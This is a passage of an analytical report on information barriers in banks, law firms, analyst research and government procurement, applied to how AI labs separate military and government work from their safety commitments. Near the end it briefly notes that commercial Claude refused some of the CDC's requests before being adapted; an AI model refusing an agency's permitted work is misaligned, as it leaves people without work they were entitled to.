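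Morgan Stanley's second case was much larger. In January 2024, the SEC (2024) announced that the bank would pay more than $249 million over leaks between June 2018 and August 2021. Shareholders who wanted to sell large blocks of stock had asked Morgan Stanley to keep their plans secret. The head of the desk that handled these sales and a subordinate told selected investors about the plans. Those investors bet against the stock and later bought shares from the block to close their bets. Morgan Stanley took less risk when it bought a block because these investors were ready to buy some of the shares. The bank had also failed to enforce the barrier between this desk and one of its trading divisions, so it couldn't properly check whether the division was trading on the same confidential information.

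The total included about $138 million in profits that Morgan Stanley had to give up, $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. Leaving aside interest and lost reputation, a firm facing those terms would expect to profit from leaks unless it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 60%. Smaller fines deter even less. Mizuho's $1.25 million fine is well below the roughly €4.4 million that the average German lending bank gained each quarter from trading its borrowers' shares.

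These cases contradict the shekel results less than they seem to. Mizuho and Morgan Stanley gave secrets to outside investors, and in the shekel data the funds that reacted to a dealer's large trades were also its clients. A barrier between two parts of a group may work well even while the group leaks information to favoured customers.

### Did enforcement make the difference?

The shekel data begin in 2019, so they don't cover any period before the enforcement that Lee and colleagues credit. They also include no banks beyond the SEC's reach, because every conglomerate in the sample does business in the United States. The data therefore can't rule out that the barriers held just as well in 2010.

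Lee and colleagues instead compare their results with earlier research. In their December 2024 draft, they note that the German study by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, which did find signs of leaks, covers 2012 to 2017, when the US was still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. On that view, the German data end too early to show the Act's full effect. But according to the Mizuho order, Dodd-Frank renumbered the rule on barriers without changing its wording. In any case, German supervisors were responsible for overseeing most of the German banks' conduct.

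Besides their dates, the two studies differ in the kind of secret involved and in how a bank could profit from a leak. The German study was about lending secrets and banks' own share trading. In the shekel study, secrets about currency orders would have passed to funds that mostly invest other people's money. A German bank kept the whole profit from a leak, whereas a bank whose fund does well may gain only through its fees.

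The link between the SEC and the shekel market is also indirect. Section 15(g) covers misuse that breaks the securities laws, and the Mizuho, Virtu and Morgan Stanley cases all concerned securities. A bank that separates its dealer from its funds for share trading may find it simplest to do the same for currencies, but that is a guess.

Massa and Rehman's older study of mutual funds is a closer comparison because those funds also belonged to the same financial groups as the banks that held the secrets. It supports the enforcement explanation, because American funds under the same regulator showed signs of leaks in the earlier period. But those secrets came from lending, and the trading was again in shares.

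By contrast, a 2022 study by Kondor and Pintér found that funds made more money when dealers in the same group did more of their trading with well-connected clients. Lee and colleagues cite it as evidence from the period after the financial crisis. The barrier is the same kind as in the shekel study, and the result suggests that information was getting through it under the post-crisis rules. Lee and colleagues reply that their own method better isolates the information one firm passes to another. That is reasonable, but it does not settle why the results differ.

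More likely, the German and Israeli results differ at least partly because some barriers are easier to keep than others. The German banks needed risk managers who could see both sides of the wall, and the trading limits those managers set could give secrets away. A bank has less need for such managers over a dealer and a fund, because the fund's investors bear most of its losses. It can therefore keep the two apart without losing something it needs to run its business. An AI lab is more like the German banks in this respect, since its safety staff need to know what happens on both sides.

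Enforcement probably matters too. In Germany, nobody had combined the records of loans and trades for supervision, so banks ran little risk of discovery. In the US, Mizuho left its head trader's access in place for years and removed it soon after the SEC started asking questions. One firm's reaction is weak evidence, but it suggests that a regulator led the firm to change its barrier, which the shekel data can't show.

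The next few years may offer a better test. The SEC brought 22% fewer actions of all kinds in its first full fiscal year under Paul Atkins, its current chairman, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, though the agency says that the number of cases is an incomplete measure of its work. Atkins has promised a return to "first principles", with a focus on fraud and harm to investors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026). National Law Review notes that the SEC under Atkins has often avoided cases that don't involve fraud, with the Virtu settlement as an exception. Lee and colleagues' explanation will look much stronger if barriers start to leak as enforcement declines. If shekel dealers and their sister funds still stay apart, the reason is probably something other than enforcement.

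### Catching leaks with statistics

Regulators who punish weak barriers can still miss leaks, because a firm can satisfy an inspector with good policies and locked systems while its staff share confidential information by phone. Tuch proposes that regulators use statistics to detect and prove that a conglomerate has traded on such information. Conglomerates would have to report quantitative measures of their trading, and regulators would test whether unusual profits could be due to coincidence or superior skill.

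The German study's test for suspicious trades shows how much data this would take. Suppose a regulator tests a single bank and accepts a 5% risk of accusing an innocent one. The usual rate of suspicious trades is about 26%, and the German lenders' rate was 32%. To have an 80% chance of catching a bank with the lenders' rate, the regulator would need to observe its trades before roughly 320 such events. If it tested all 28 German lending banks and all were innocent, it would still expect to flag one or two.

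Such statistics would therefore work better for deciding whom to investigate than for proving a case on their own. A regulator that found a suspicious pattern could ask for the traders' messages and phone records. Tuch acknowledges the strategy's limits and expects some help from the Volcker Rule's ban on proprietary trading. Lawmakers meant the rule to make banks safer, but a bank that can't trade for its own profit also has less use for its clients' secrets.

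Tuch's proposal also depends on someone outside the bank having records from both sides of the barrier, as the German researchers did. For an AI company, an outside enforcer would need access to both its commercial logs and the logs from classified networks.

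## Do screens in law firms protect clients?

Nobody compares the records on both sides of a law firm's screens the way the German researchers did for banks. American law firms answer mostly to their clients, who can complain to a disciplinary body or ask a judge to remove a firm from a case. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether that is enough.

*Can Ethical Screens Resolve Conflicts of Interest?* (Minkoff, Lockhart and Syracuse, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented letter. A manufacturer is fighting a rival in an antitrust lawsuit, and three of its lawyers want to join the firm that represents the rival. One of them, Tom, has run the case for years and makes the major decisions. Another has questioned a couple of mid-level witnesses, and the third, Alan, has mostly done legal research. If they move, lawyers working against the manufacturer will have colleagues who know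 its secrets.

### Imputation and how a screen lifts it

Traditionally, the new firm would have to give up the case. Under the rule of imputation, one lawyer's conflict counts as the whole firm's. If Tom may not act against the manufacturer, neither may any of Tom's new colleagues, even one in another city who has never met Tom. The official comment in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* treats a firm as essentially one lawyer for purposes of loyalty. In banking law, by contrast, a barrier within a firm allows it to be treated as two firms.

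A screen is an information barrier in a law firm that isolates one lawyer or team from a matter. It lifts imputation, so that the new arrival stays off the case and everyone else can carry on. Since 2009, the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023), a model for the states to copy, has let firms do this without the former client's consent if they meet four conditions:

- Timely isolation. The firm must keep the lawyer out of the matter from early enough that nothing has a chance to leak.
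- No share of the fee. The screened lawyer may not receive any part of what the firm earns from the matter.
- Written notice. The firm promptly describes the screen to the former client, states that it is complying with the rules, mentions that a tribunal may review the arrangement, and agrees to answer questions and objections.
- Certification. The screened lawyer and a partner confirm in writing that they have complied, at reasonable intervals if the former client asks, and again when the screen ends.

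The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2021) has a similar list, including a ban on communications across the screen, and adds that whether a screen is effective depends on the case.

Notice lets the person whose secrets are at stake question the screen. AI companies have no similar duty to notify the people who rely on their safety commitments. OpenAI, for instance, can grant a customer an exception to its usage policy without making the exception public.

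The model rule covers only conflicts that a lawyer brings from a previous firm. According to an ethics opinion summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, a firm can't use screening to insulate its existing lawyers from each other's conflicts. Suppose a firm's Boston office advises a company and its New York office is asked to sue that company. Even a perfect screen between the offices wouldn't make the lawsuit acceptable, because the company objects to its own lawyers working against it. The firm would need consent from both clients, and some conflicts are too serious for consent to resolve.

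An AI company's position is closer to this case than to Tom's. The company must serve a military customer and keep its safety commitments to the public at the same time, whereas Tom's duty to the manufacturer is left over from an earlier job.

Each state decides how much of the model rule to adopt. New York long rejected most screens. Its highest court once disqualified a firm because an associate had handled depositions for the other side, and held that a screen couldn't cure the conflict. In January 2025, the state began to allow screens for most lawyers who change firms. In litigation, it still doesn't allow them for lawyers who took a substantial part in managing the case or had continuous, substantial authority over decisions. Minkoff and colleagues conclude that Tom's arrival would probably still disqualify the new firm, while a screen would be enough for the other two. Alan also benefits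 from a family trust that owns a third of the manufacturer, but under the new rule this personal interest probably wouldn't count against Alan's colleagues.

New York therefore infers what a lawyer knows from the lawyer's role. Roles are easy to check but are an imprecise guide, since a junior researcher may have read the most damaging document in the case.

### The English test

English judges approach the same problem as a question of risk. When the House of Lords stopped KPMG from tracing the Brunei agency's money, Lord Millett set out a test that applies to solicitors as well as to accountants who help with lawsuits:

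1. The former client has to show that the firm holds its confidential information, and that this may be relevant to new work for someone with opposing interests.
2. The firm then has to prove that there is no real risk of the information reaching the people who do the new work. A fanciful or theoretical risk doesn't count, but a real one is enough even if it is small.
3. In judging this, the court assumes that information moves around inside a firm unless the firm takes special measures to stop it.

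KPMG failed at the second step despite its restricted room and separate servers, though Lord Millett accepted that a barrier could pass in principle. A firm that met all four American conditions might still lose in England if the judge found a real risk of a leak.

The English test protects only the former client's confidences, because the firm's duty of loyalty ends when its work for the client ends. Under both English and American law, a firm still needs a current client's consent to act against them, even if it sets up a screen.

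The second step matters because a former client can't see inside the firm and could rarely prove a leak. A comparable rule would require an AI company to show that it keeps its safety commitments on a classified network, instead of leaving outsiders to show that it doesn't.

### What Illinois firms found hard

The best evidence on how firms handle conflicts in practice comes from interviews by Susan Shapiro, a sociologist at the American Bar Foundation. *Everests of the Mundane* (Shapiro, 2000) describes her visits to 128 law firms across Illinois. She chose firms at random within groups defined by size and location, and 92% of those she selected took part. The participating firms made up less than 1% of the state's firms but employed about a fifth of its lawyers. At each firm, she interviewed the person most responsible for handling conflicts, for an average of 75 minutes.

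She asked these people about their most difficult conflicts and collected more than a hundred accounts. Only seven depended on a question of law, such as who counts as a client. The others were mostly about money, angry colleagues and clients who felt betrayed. One Chicago lawyer told her, "There are no difficult conflicts. There are painful conflicts," and gave the example of having to turn away a case worth $300,000 or $400,000 in fees.

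Firms often turned away work because of conflicts of interest. Two of the very large ones estimated that they lost between a third and more than half of all cases this way, and even a ten-lawyer firm in a small town lost about $100,000 a year. Partners fought over whose client the firm should keep. About nine-tenths of those interviewed at firms with 100 or more lawyers said this happened at least occasionally, compared with a third at smaller firms.

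Like the trading limits in German banks, a law firm's refusal to take a case can hint at the secret that its screen is meant to protect. A company telephoned a partner at one firm and explained the facts of a pollution case. When the papers arrived, the firm discovered that the company wanted to sue other polluters, including one of the firm's existing clients. The firm declined the case, returned the papers and set up a screen around what the partner had heard. A few weeks later, the existing client asked the firm to defend it. The firm refused and felt unable to explain why, even when the client's general counsel demanded a reason. The client suspected that the firm had some connection with the other side.

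In a later article, *If it Ain't Broke…*, Shapiro (2003) used the Illinois research to argue that clients' confidences may be safer where firms can set up screens without their consent, even though clients would seem better protected if they could veto a screen. Her earlier interviews suggest how this could happen. A firm that needs consent may lose a client or a new partner by admitting a conflict, so it has a reason to decide that no conflict exists and take no precautions. If the firm can set up a screen without consent, it risks much less by admitting the conflict.

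The argument is plausible, but the Illinois interviews can't confirm it. Shapiro kept to one state to prevent differences in the rules from confusing her results, so she had no comparable sample from a state that required consent. The people she interviewed also ran their firms' conflict procedures. They knew a lot about the cases they had turned down, but they may never have learnt of a leak, or may not have wanted to admit one.

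Shapiro also criticized how the American Bar Association (ABA) makes its rules. An ABA commission set up to revise them had relied on people who volunteered their views, many of whom had a stake in the outcome. She thought it should have studied states that already allowed screening.

### The vote of 226 to 191

The ABA's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, rejected a screening rule in 2002. In August 2008, it voted 192 to 191 to postpone a new proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ABA Stands Pat on Lateral Lawyer Rules*. ABA Journal's *ABA House OKs Lateral Lawyer Ethics Rule Change* reports that the proposal passed in February 2009 by 226 votes to 191. Delegates had first rejected a narrower version by 267 votes to 182. It would have allowed a screen only if the lawyer had no substantial role in the earlier case and no material information about it. Twenty-four states already had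 some form of screening.

Supporters of screens wanted lawyers to be able to change jobs. Andrew Perlman, a law professor at Suffolk University, told Holland (2009, *ABA ammends Model Rule of Professional Conduct at February Boston meeting*) that firms had grown so large that a new recruit's former clients were increasingly likely to conflict with the firm's current ones. Opponents answered that a firm could ask the former client for permission. John Berry, representing the lawyers who advise and staff bar regulators, told the delegates that a firm would have no trouble getting consent if clients really didn't mind.

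A former client may also refuse for reasons other than fear of a leak, such as wanting to deprive its opponent of a good law firm in the middle of a case. The New York County Lawyers Association made a related point in a report listed in the American Bar Association's *Materials on House Report 109*, arguing that strict imputation tempts opponents to seek disqualification.

Paula Boggs, the general counsel of Starbucks, pointed out that the rules already let a lawyer leave the Justice Department for a firm that was fighting it in court, as long as the firm screened the lawyer. She asked why a screen that works for former government lawyers wouldn't work for everyone else. This is a good argument for consistency, but it assumes that the government screens work. The usual reason for the exception is instead that a stricter rule would discourage lawyers from public service.

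Lawrence Fox, a Philadelphia litigator who led the opposition, thought a lawyer who changed firms would have a powerful incentive to share secrets to win favour with new colleagues. The ban on sharing the fee helps only partly, because the firm can reward the lawyer in other ways, such as promotion. Lucian Pera, a delegate who supported the change, replied that it makes no sense to write ethics rules on the assumption that lawyers won't follow them. Securities regulators come close to making that assumption about brokers, since they forbid misuse of confidential information and also require brokers to monitor their staff.

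Screens can also fail through honest mistakes. Andrew Kaufman of Harvard Law School worried about large firms with dozens of screens at once, because people "speak when they shouldn't". If a firm had 40 screens, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 33%, assuming the failures were independent. These figures are invented, but they show how a firm could leak regularly even if each screen were reliable.

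Other objections would remain even if every screen were perfect. James McCauley, ethics counsel of the Virginia State Bar, complained that a lawyer with a substantial role in a case could abandon the client and join the adversary's firm. Bernabe (2009), in a blog post, shared a colleague's concern that the new rule didn't say whether heavy involvement in the earlier case was by itself a reason for a court to disqualify the new firm. The harm here is disloyalty, which evidence about leaks can't rule out. Whether it should count depends on what a firm owes the former clients of its new recruits. Under English law, it owes them only confidentiality.

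### What an absence of complaints can show

The supporters' main evidence came from Illinois, which had allowed screening since 1990. Mary Robinson, who used to run the state's disciplinary commission for lawyers, reported that none of the 93,000 complaints it received during her fifteen years there alleged a breach of a screen. Fox replied that breaches go unreported because they "all take place behind a black curtain".

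Fox's objection is largely right. The total of 93,000 is less informative than it looks, because complaints about missed deadlines or stolen funds reveal nothing about screens. The relevant figure is the number of complaints about screens that one would expect if they leaked:

Expected complaints = number of screens × share that leak × chance that the client notices and complains

Suppose Illinois firms set up 1,000 screens in those years and 50 leaked. If each affected client had a 10% chance of noticing and complaining, the chance of no complaints would be only about 0.5%, so the silence would be strong evidence against that many leaks. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of no complaints would be about 60%, and the silence would be very weak evidence. The real chance of a client noticing and complaining is unknown but probably low, because a client who loses a lawsuit can rarely tell whether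 the other side had inside help or just better arguments.

Robinson's figure is some evidence against the possibility that many former clients believed screens were failing. A client needs only a suspicion to file a complaint, so if many had been suspicious, some would probably have gone to the commission. But they could also have asked a judge to disqualify the firm, which would have protected their case more directly. A study of disqualification motions or malpractice insurers' claims would therefore be a better test than disciplinary complaints. Statistical tests like those for banks would be harder to run, because a leaked legal strategy usually leaves no record like the trades that may reveal a leaked trade secret.

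A lack of complaints from a classified network would be even weaker evidence that an AI company was keeping its safety commitments there. Many of the people a misused model could harm wouldn't know anyone had used it, and those who did might not be allowed to say so.

### The insider trading charges of 2026

On 6 May 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against 30 people over merger information allegedly taken from leading law firms. *Thirty Individuals Charged in Global Insider Trading Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, describes a decade-long scheme that involved nearly 30 deals and made tens of millions of dollars. Prosecutors allege that a corporate lawyer who worked at several large firms read confidential documents on the firms' computer networks, including some about deals the lawyer didn't work on. Middlemen then allegedly passed the information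 to traders, who paid part of their profits back up the chain.

According to the release, this lawyer was on leave from a firm in June 2022 but still opened files about a possible takeover of iRobot, which makes robot vacuums. Nine days later, another defendant allegedly bought iRobot securities. Members of the group allegedly used burner phones and coded language to avoid detection.

These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty. At least four of the 30 had already pleaded guilty, according to a law firm's summary, Mintz's *Boston insider trading prosecutions* (2026). The SEC brought a parallel case against 21 people.

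The charges are more about individuals' access to documents than about screens between clients. A screen keeps a known person away from a known matter, whereas the lawyer in the iRobot example allegedly browsed files that the firm hadn't closed off. In Bloomberg Government's *M&A Insider Trading Allegations Threaten Big Law Reputations* (2026), Milan Markovic, a law professor at Texas A&M, asked why "a random associate" should "need to have access to deal information" from someone else's deal. Latham & Watkins, one of the firms Bloomberg Government identified, said the alleged conduct would seriously violate its "robust policies and procedures". The indictments describe the firms as victims.

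If prosecutors prove their case, it will support Fox's point that leaks can stay hidden for years. It will also show a weakness in certification, since a lawyer willing to sell secrets would presumably sign a false statement about them. Logs of who opens which files would be harder to evade if someone reviews them.

The access rules on classified networks would make the kind of browsing alleged here much harder, but they would also keep out a safety researcher looking for unreported problems.

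## Can a barrier contain a conflict of incentives?

A stock analyst who knows none of a bank's secrets can still have an incentive conflict, just from knowing which companies pay the bank.

Investment banks earn fees when companies issue shares or merge. They also employ analysts, who advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell those companies' shares. Investors want an honest opinion, but a company choosing a bank would rather have a flattering one. In the late 1990s, bankers had several ways to get flattering opinions from analysts. *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes investigators' allegations that bankers evaluated analysts' performance, which affected their pay, and influenced which companies they covered, and that analysts joined sales pitches to prospective clients. At one point, buy recommendations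 outnumbered sell recommendations by 35 to 1.

Michaely and Womack studied underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares to investors, and found that shares recommended by the underwriters' analysts did worse than those recommended by unaffiliated brokers. This is evidence against the explanation that the banks' analysts knew their clients better and saw strengths that others missed, because better knowledge should have led to better picks.

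### What the 2003 settlement changed

In April 2003, ten large banks settled with the SEC and other authorities in what became known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement. Two more settled on much the same terms in 2004. The banks paid more than $1.4 billion in total and had to reorganise their research departments. Around the same time, the industry's self-regulators wrote rules for all brokers, which were stricter than the settlement in some areas and looser in others. The main differences, based on GAO's comparison, were these:

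| | The 12 sanctioned banks | All brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Research and banking report separately | No banker may supervise an analyst |
| Pay | No link to banking revenue, but the whole firm's results may count | No pay for specific deals, and no credit for helping the bankers |
| Offices | Physically separate | No similar rule |
| Research budget | Set without input from bankers or regard to banking revenue | No similar rule |
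| Choice of companies to cover | No input from bankers | No similar rule |
| Talking about possible deals | Through research managers, or with a lawyer or compliance officer present | No similar rule |

The supervised contact is interesting for AI labs because it lets a professional judgement cross the barrier while limiting the pressure the other side can apply in return. A committee deciding whether to take on a deal could ask an analyst's opinion with the bankers in the room, but the analyst also had to have a chance to speak to the committee without them.

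The pay rule barred analysts from earning a bonus for winning a client, but they could still earn more when the whole bank did well, and investment banking might supply much of the bank's profit.

### Did the bias go away?

The most informative study compares the banks that regulators punished with those they didn't. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises this study, which Larocque wrote with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller. The study covers recommendations from 1998 to 2009. The researchers measured how far each recommendation was from the median recommendation among all analysts covering the same stock. They counted an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares or debt, or had advised it on a merger.

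Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were too optimistic at both the 12 sanctioned banks and the other banks. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It stayed strong at the other banks, even though the new industry rules applied to them too.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found a more mixed improvement. They compared recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. In the later period, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations overall also became less informative to investors.

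A longer study looks at companies in the first year after they sold shares to the public. Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023), in *Analysts' Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, examined 3,732 American share offerings from 1994 to 2014, and 1,278 in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They scored each recommendation from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). In simplified form, their model is

Score = β₁ × Lead underwriter + β₂ × Co-manager + broker and analyst traits + company effect + error

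The company effect means that the model compares analysts covering the same company. A negative β₁ means that the lead underwriter's analysts were more optimistic than unaffiliated analysts. In the US, β₁ was −0.24 before the rules changed in July 2002, a difference of about a quarter of a step on the recommendation scale. Afterwards it was +0.05, so the lead underwriter's analysts were very slightly more pessimistic than unaffiliated analysts. In Europe, where new rules came two to three years later, β₁ went from −0.47 to −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

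Investors seem to have noticed the conflict of incentives. Before the American rules changed, a "strong buy" from the lead underwriter's analyst moved the share price by 1.4 percentage points less than one from an unaffiliated analyst. That gap disappeared after the change, but investors began to treat a "hold" from an affiliated analyst as worse news than a "hold" from anyone else, perhaps because they suspected it meant "sell". This fits the reluctance that Kadan and colleagues found.

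Boissin and colleagues found no remaining bias among lead underwriters, while Larocque's study found that bias persisted at the unsanctioned banks. Differences in method may explain this. Boissin and colleagues averaged across all brokers and looked only at newly listed companies. The sanctioned banks probably handled many of those companies' offerings, so their improvement could have masked a lack of improvement at other banks. Larocque's study also counted debt and merger clients, which Boissin and colleagues left out.

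### The wall, the pay or the penalty?

Regulators introduced the reforms at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which ones led to the improvement. GAO reviewed ten studies and warned against crediting any single reform. Some of the change wasn't due to the reforms. The ratio of buy to sell recommendations fell from 35:1 in mid-2000 to 3:1 in June 2003, but the decline began about two years before the first of the new rules, as technology shares were collapsing.

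A falling market affected both groups of banks, though, so it can't easily explain why bias fell so much further at the sanctioned ones. The basic pay rule can't easily explain it either, since no broker could pay analysts for specific deals. The remaining explanations are that the sanctioned banks had a stricter wall and that they had been investigated and fined. Larocque and colleagues favour the second, arguing that punishment made banks expect to lose more from publishing biased research.

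One of their findings suggests the wall wasn't enough by itself. The remaining bias at the sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while new analysts showed none. Both groups worked behind the same wall, so if the wall had removed the bias directly, it should have done so for both. The researchers think the banks changed which analysts they hired, how they trained them or what their culture rewarded. Longer-serving analysts might also have kept up friendships with clients, which rules about bankers couldn't end.

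Bias persisted among both old and new analysts at the unsanctioned banks, so turnover alone doesn't explain why it fell at the sanctioned ones. Executives at the sanctioned banks had probably decided that biased research was too expensive. This is an inference from comparing the two groups, and regulators didn't choose which banks to sanction at random. The 12 sanctioned banks may have had the worst habits or the most public reputations to repair.

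For two to three years, American brokers worked under the new rules at home but not in Europe. Boissin and colleagues found that during this time American lead underwriters stopped being significantly more optimistic about European companies than unaffiliated European brokers were, whereas European lead underwriters carried on as before. Compared with American brokers that had no role in the offering, the American lead underwriters' extra optimism fell from about 0.39 to 0.20 of a step. The interim period has only 536 recommendations, so neither figure is precise. If the result is right, a company that changes its practice in one part of its business may carry the change into another where nobody requires it, which is what an AI lab promises to do.

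The wall itself seems to have worked reasonably well. Between 2005 and 2010, the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, and its predecessors examined the sanctioned banks' compliance with the settlement 36 times and found deficiencies in eight cases, according to GAO. Most were minor, though at one bank the system for blocking messages between analysts and bankers failed for nearly nine months. Investor groups pointed out that analysts and bankers could meet outside the office. Two of the independent monitors accepted this, but their reports suggest that separate offices reminded people they weren't supposed to talk.

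### Incentives that survived

Even a perfect wall between analysts and bankers leaves other rewards in place, such as the prospect of a job at another bank. Serafeim, Wu and a co-author (2017) studied analysts who cover banks, which are also the firms most likely to hire them. These analysts' first earnings forecast of the year for a possible future employer was relatively optimistic, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which made it easier for the bank to beat expectations. They didn't do this for banks unlikely to hire them. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

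After the settlement, many analysts also began naming "top picks" among the shares they rated as buys. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that the companies picked were more likely to be clients of the analyst's own bank. The top picks also had greater investment value than ordinary buy recommendations, so favouritism can't be the whole explanation.

The prospect of a large fee could still lead banks to break the rules. In 2014, FINRA fined ten firms for using their analysts to compete for Toys "R" Us's investment banking business. Seven of the ten were among the banks sanctioned a decade earlier.

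The settlement has now ended. A court dropped its pay and reporting terms in 2010 because industry rules had similar requirements. SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that the SEC agreed in December 2025 to end the rest, and FINRA reports that the court approved. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that banks had objected to the supervised conversations. The remaining rule, FINRA Rule 2241, requires policies to manage conflicts but gives firms more freedom in how they do it. An SEC commissioner, in a statement republished by Mondo Visione, said that the remaining rules "are not weaker protections" and that the change would lead to more research. If bias fell because banks feared punishment, it should stay low for as long as they still expect punishment, even if lawyers sit in on fewer conversations.

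### Three kinds of conflict in government contracts

US procurement law already distinguishes between conflicts that a barrier can fix and those it can't. The government often hires one company to advise it on buying from others, and the adviser may have a stake in the answer. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* names three kinds of organisational conflict that have emerged from case law:

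- Unequal access to information. A contractor learns something non-public in one government job, such as a rival's prices, that would help it win another.
- Biased ground rules. A contractor helps to write the requirements for a competition that it, or a sister company, could then enter.
- Impaired objectivity. A contractor has to judge its own work or products, or those of a company whose success it profits from.

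A firewall works well when the conflict is unequal access to information. If the people preparing a bid never see the rival's prices, the company gains no advantage from having them. A firewall helps less with biased ground rules. It can stop the drafters from tipping off the bidding team, but the drafters still know what their employer sells and can write the requirements to match. Impaired objectivity doesn't depend on anyone sharing information, so a firewall doesn't prevent it.

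The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, made this distinction in its 1995 decision on Aetna Government Health Plans. A company helping the government evaluate bids for military health care had a sister company that was a subcontractor to one of the bidders. The office accepted that a barrier between the two companies might address unequal access to information, but held that it was virtually irrelevant to impaired objectivity. The evaluator's parent company would profit from a favourable evaluation of that bidder even if the two subsidiaries never spoke.

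Two decisions from 2006 show when a firewall can help even with this kind of conflict. The Defense Department had chosen ITT to advise it on the use of radio frequencies, although ITT also made equipment that depended on them. A rival, Alion Science and Technology, complained, and the office ruled in January that the department had been unreasonable to treat the conflict as minor. In September, it accepted a revised plan in which subcontractors, behind a firewall from ITT, would do the work that posed a conflict. Unlike in the Aetna case, the judgement moved to companies that didn't make the equipment, so the firewall only had to keep ITT from influencing them.

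These rules have long been in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. A January 2025 proposal (Federal Register, 2025) would have moved them to a new subpart 3.12 and, according to Fox Rothschild, written the three categories into the regulation. The government has since begun rewriting the whole rulebook. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that the new Part 3 omits the proposal, leaving it for a separate rulemaking. The numbering could still change because the government opened formal rulemaking on more than 20 parts of the FAR in June 2026 (Perry and McCabe, 2026, *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) continues to progress*).

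### A safety team and its largest customer

Suppose an AI lab earns $10 billion a year, $2 billion of it from one customer. That customer wants a new model, and the lab's safety team has to judge whether the model is fit for the customer's purpose. The safety and sales teams have separate managers, but both managers report to the chief executive, and everyone owns shares in the lab. In procurement terms, this is impaired objectivity, because the lab is judging its own product.

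The lab puts a barrier between the two teams. Sales staff can't contact the reviewers except with a compliance officer present, and can't see a draft of the review. The effects would be roughly these:

| Source of pressure | Does the barrier remove it? |
|---|---|
| A sales manager asks a reviewer to hurry up or soften a finding | Mostly, unless they talk privately |
| Sales staff lobby against a draft before the team finishes it | Yes |
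| A reviewer would get a bonus if the deal closed | No, but a pay rule could |
| A reviewer owns $2 million of shares, which might lose a fifth of their value if the customer left | No |
| The chief executive sets the safety team's budget and can overrule it | No |

The lab could also hide the customer's name and the size of the contract from reviewers. But reviewers need to know the use to judge whether the model is safe, because a model that is safe for summarising maintenance records may not be safe for choosing targets. A reviewer who knows the use can probably guess the customer.

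The evidence on analysts suggests that any remaining bias might appear as a reluctance to fail weak models. Reviewers might stop praising a weak model but still choose "approve with conditions", much as an analyst chooses "hold". A lab could check for this by comparing how often the team fails models for large and small customers at similar levels of measured risk.

Suppose the reviewers resist all this and report honestly that the model has a 10% chance of failing seriously in this customer's hands. The lab's safety framework forbids release at that level of risk. A failure would cause $12 billion in damage, of which the lab would bear $3 billion. The contract is worth $600 million in profit.

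The expected damage is 10% of $12 billion, or $1.2 billion, so an executive who counted everyone's losses would turn the contract down. But the lab's own expected loss is only $300 million, so an executive who counted just the lab's money would override the team and expect to gain $300 million. Rules about who may talk to whom don't change this calculation.

If outsiders had a 50% chance of discovering that the lab had broken its framework, a fine of more than $600 million would wipe out the expected gain. If a regulator punished the lab only after the model failed, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion, because the model would fail only one time in ten. This is a reason to penalise the broken commitment itself, as the SEC does with weak barriers.

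Executives care about more than money, and some would refuse the contract without any threat of a fine. Bias isn't inevitable when divisions share executives, either. It fell at the sanctioned banks even though their analysts and bankers still answered to the same senior managers, probably because those managers now had something to lose. But a fine deters a breach only if someone might discover it. If the customer used the model on a classified network, outsiders might have only a 5% chance of finding out, and the fine for breaking the framework would have to exceed $6 billion to be a deterrent.

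## How have AI companies separated government work, and do their policies stay the same?

AI companies separate their government work in five main ways. They set up subsidiaries, build government variants (versions of a model trained, configured or filtered differently for government customers), run models on a contractor's platform inside a classified network, assign staff with security clearances, and agree to separate contract terms. They do this mostly because of security rules and customers' demands, and rarely because of conflicts of interest.

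OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic have all given the Pentagon looser terms than their ordinary customers get. The companies differ in how much they disclose about these terms and in who can change the safeguards afterwards.

### Five forms of separation

*Introducing Google Public Sector* (Kurian, 2022) announced a new Google subsidiary that would sell cloud services to US government bodies and schools. The subsidiary has its own board, sales force, engineers, and compliance and security staff. Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described the board as a "feedback channel" to make sure products meet customers' needs. The board brings customers' wishes into Google, which is nearly the opposite of the purpose of a bank's barrier.

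Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of Claude variants for national security customers. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The order also shows why agencies want variants. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the CDC and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's work.

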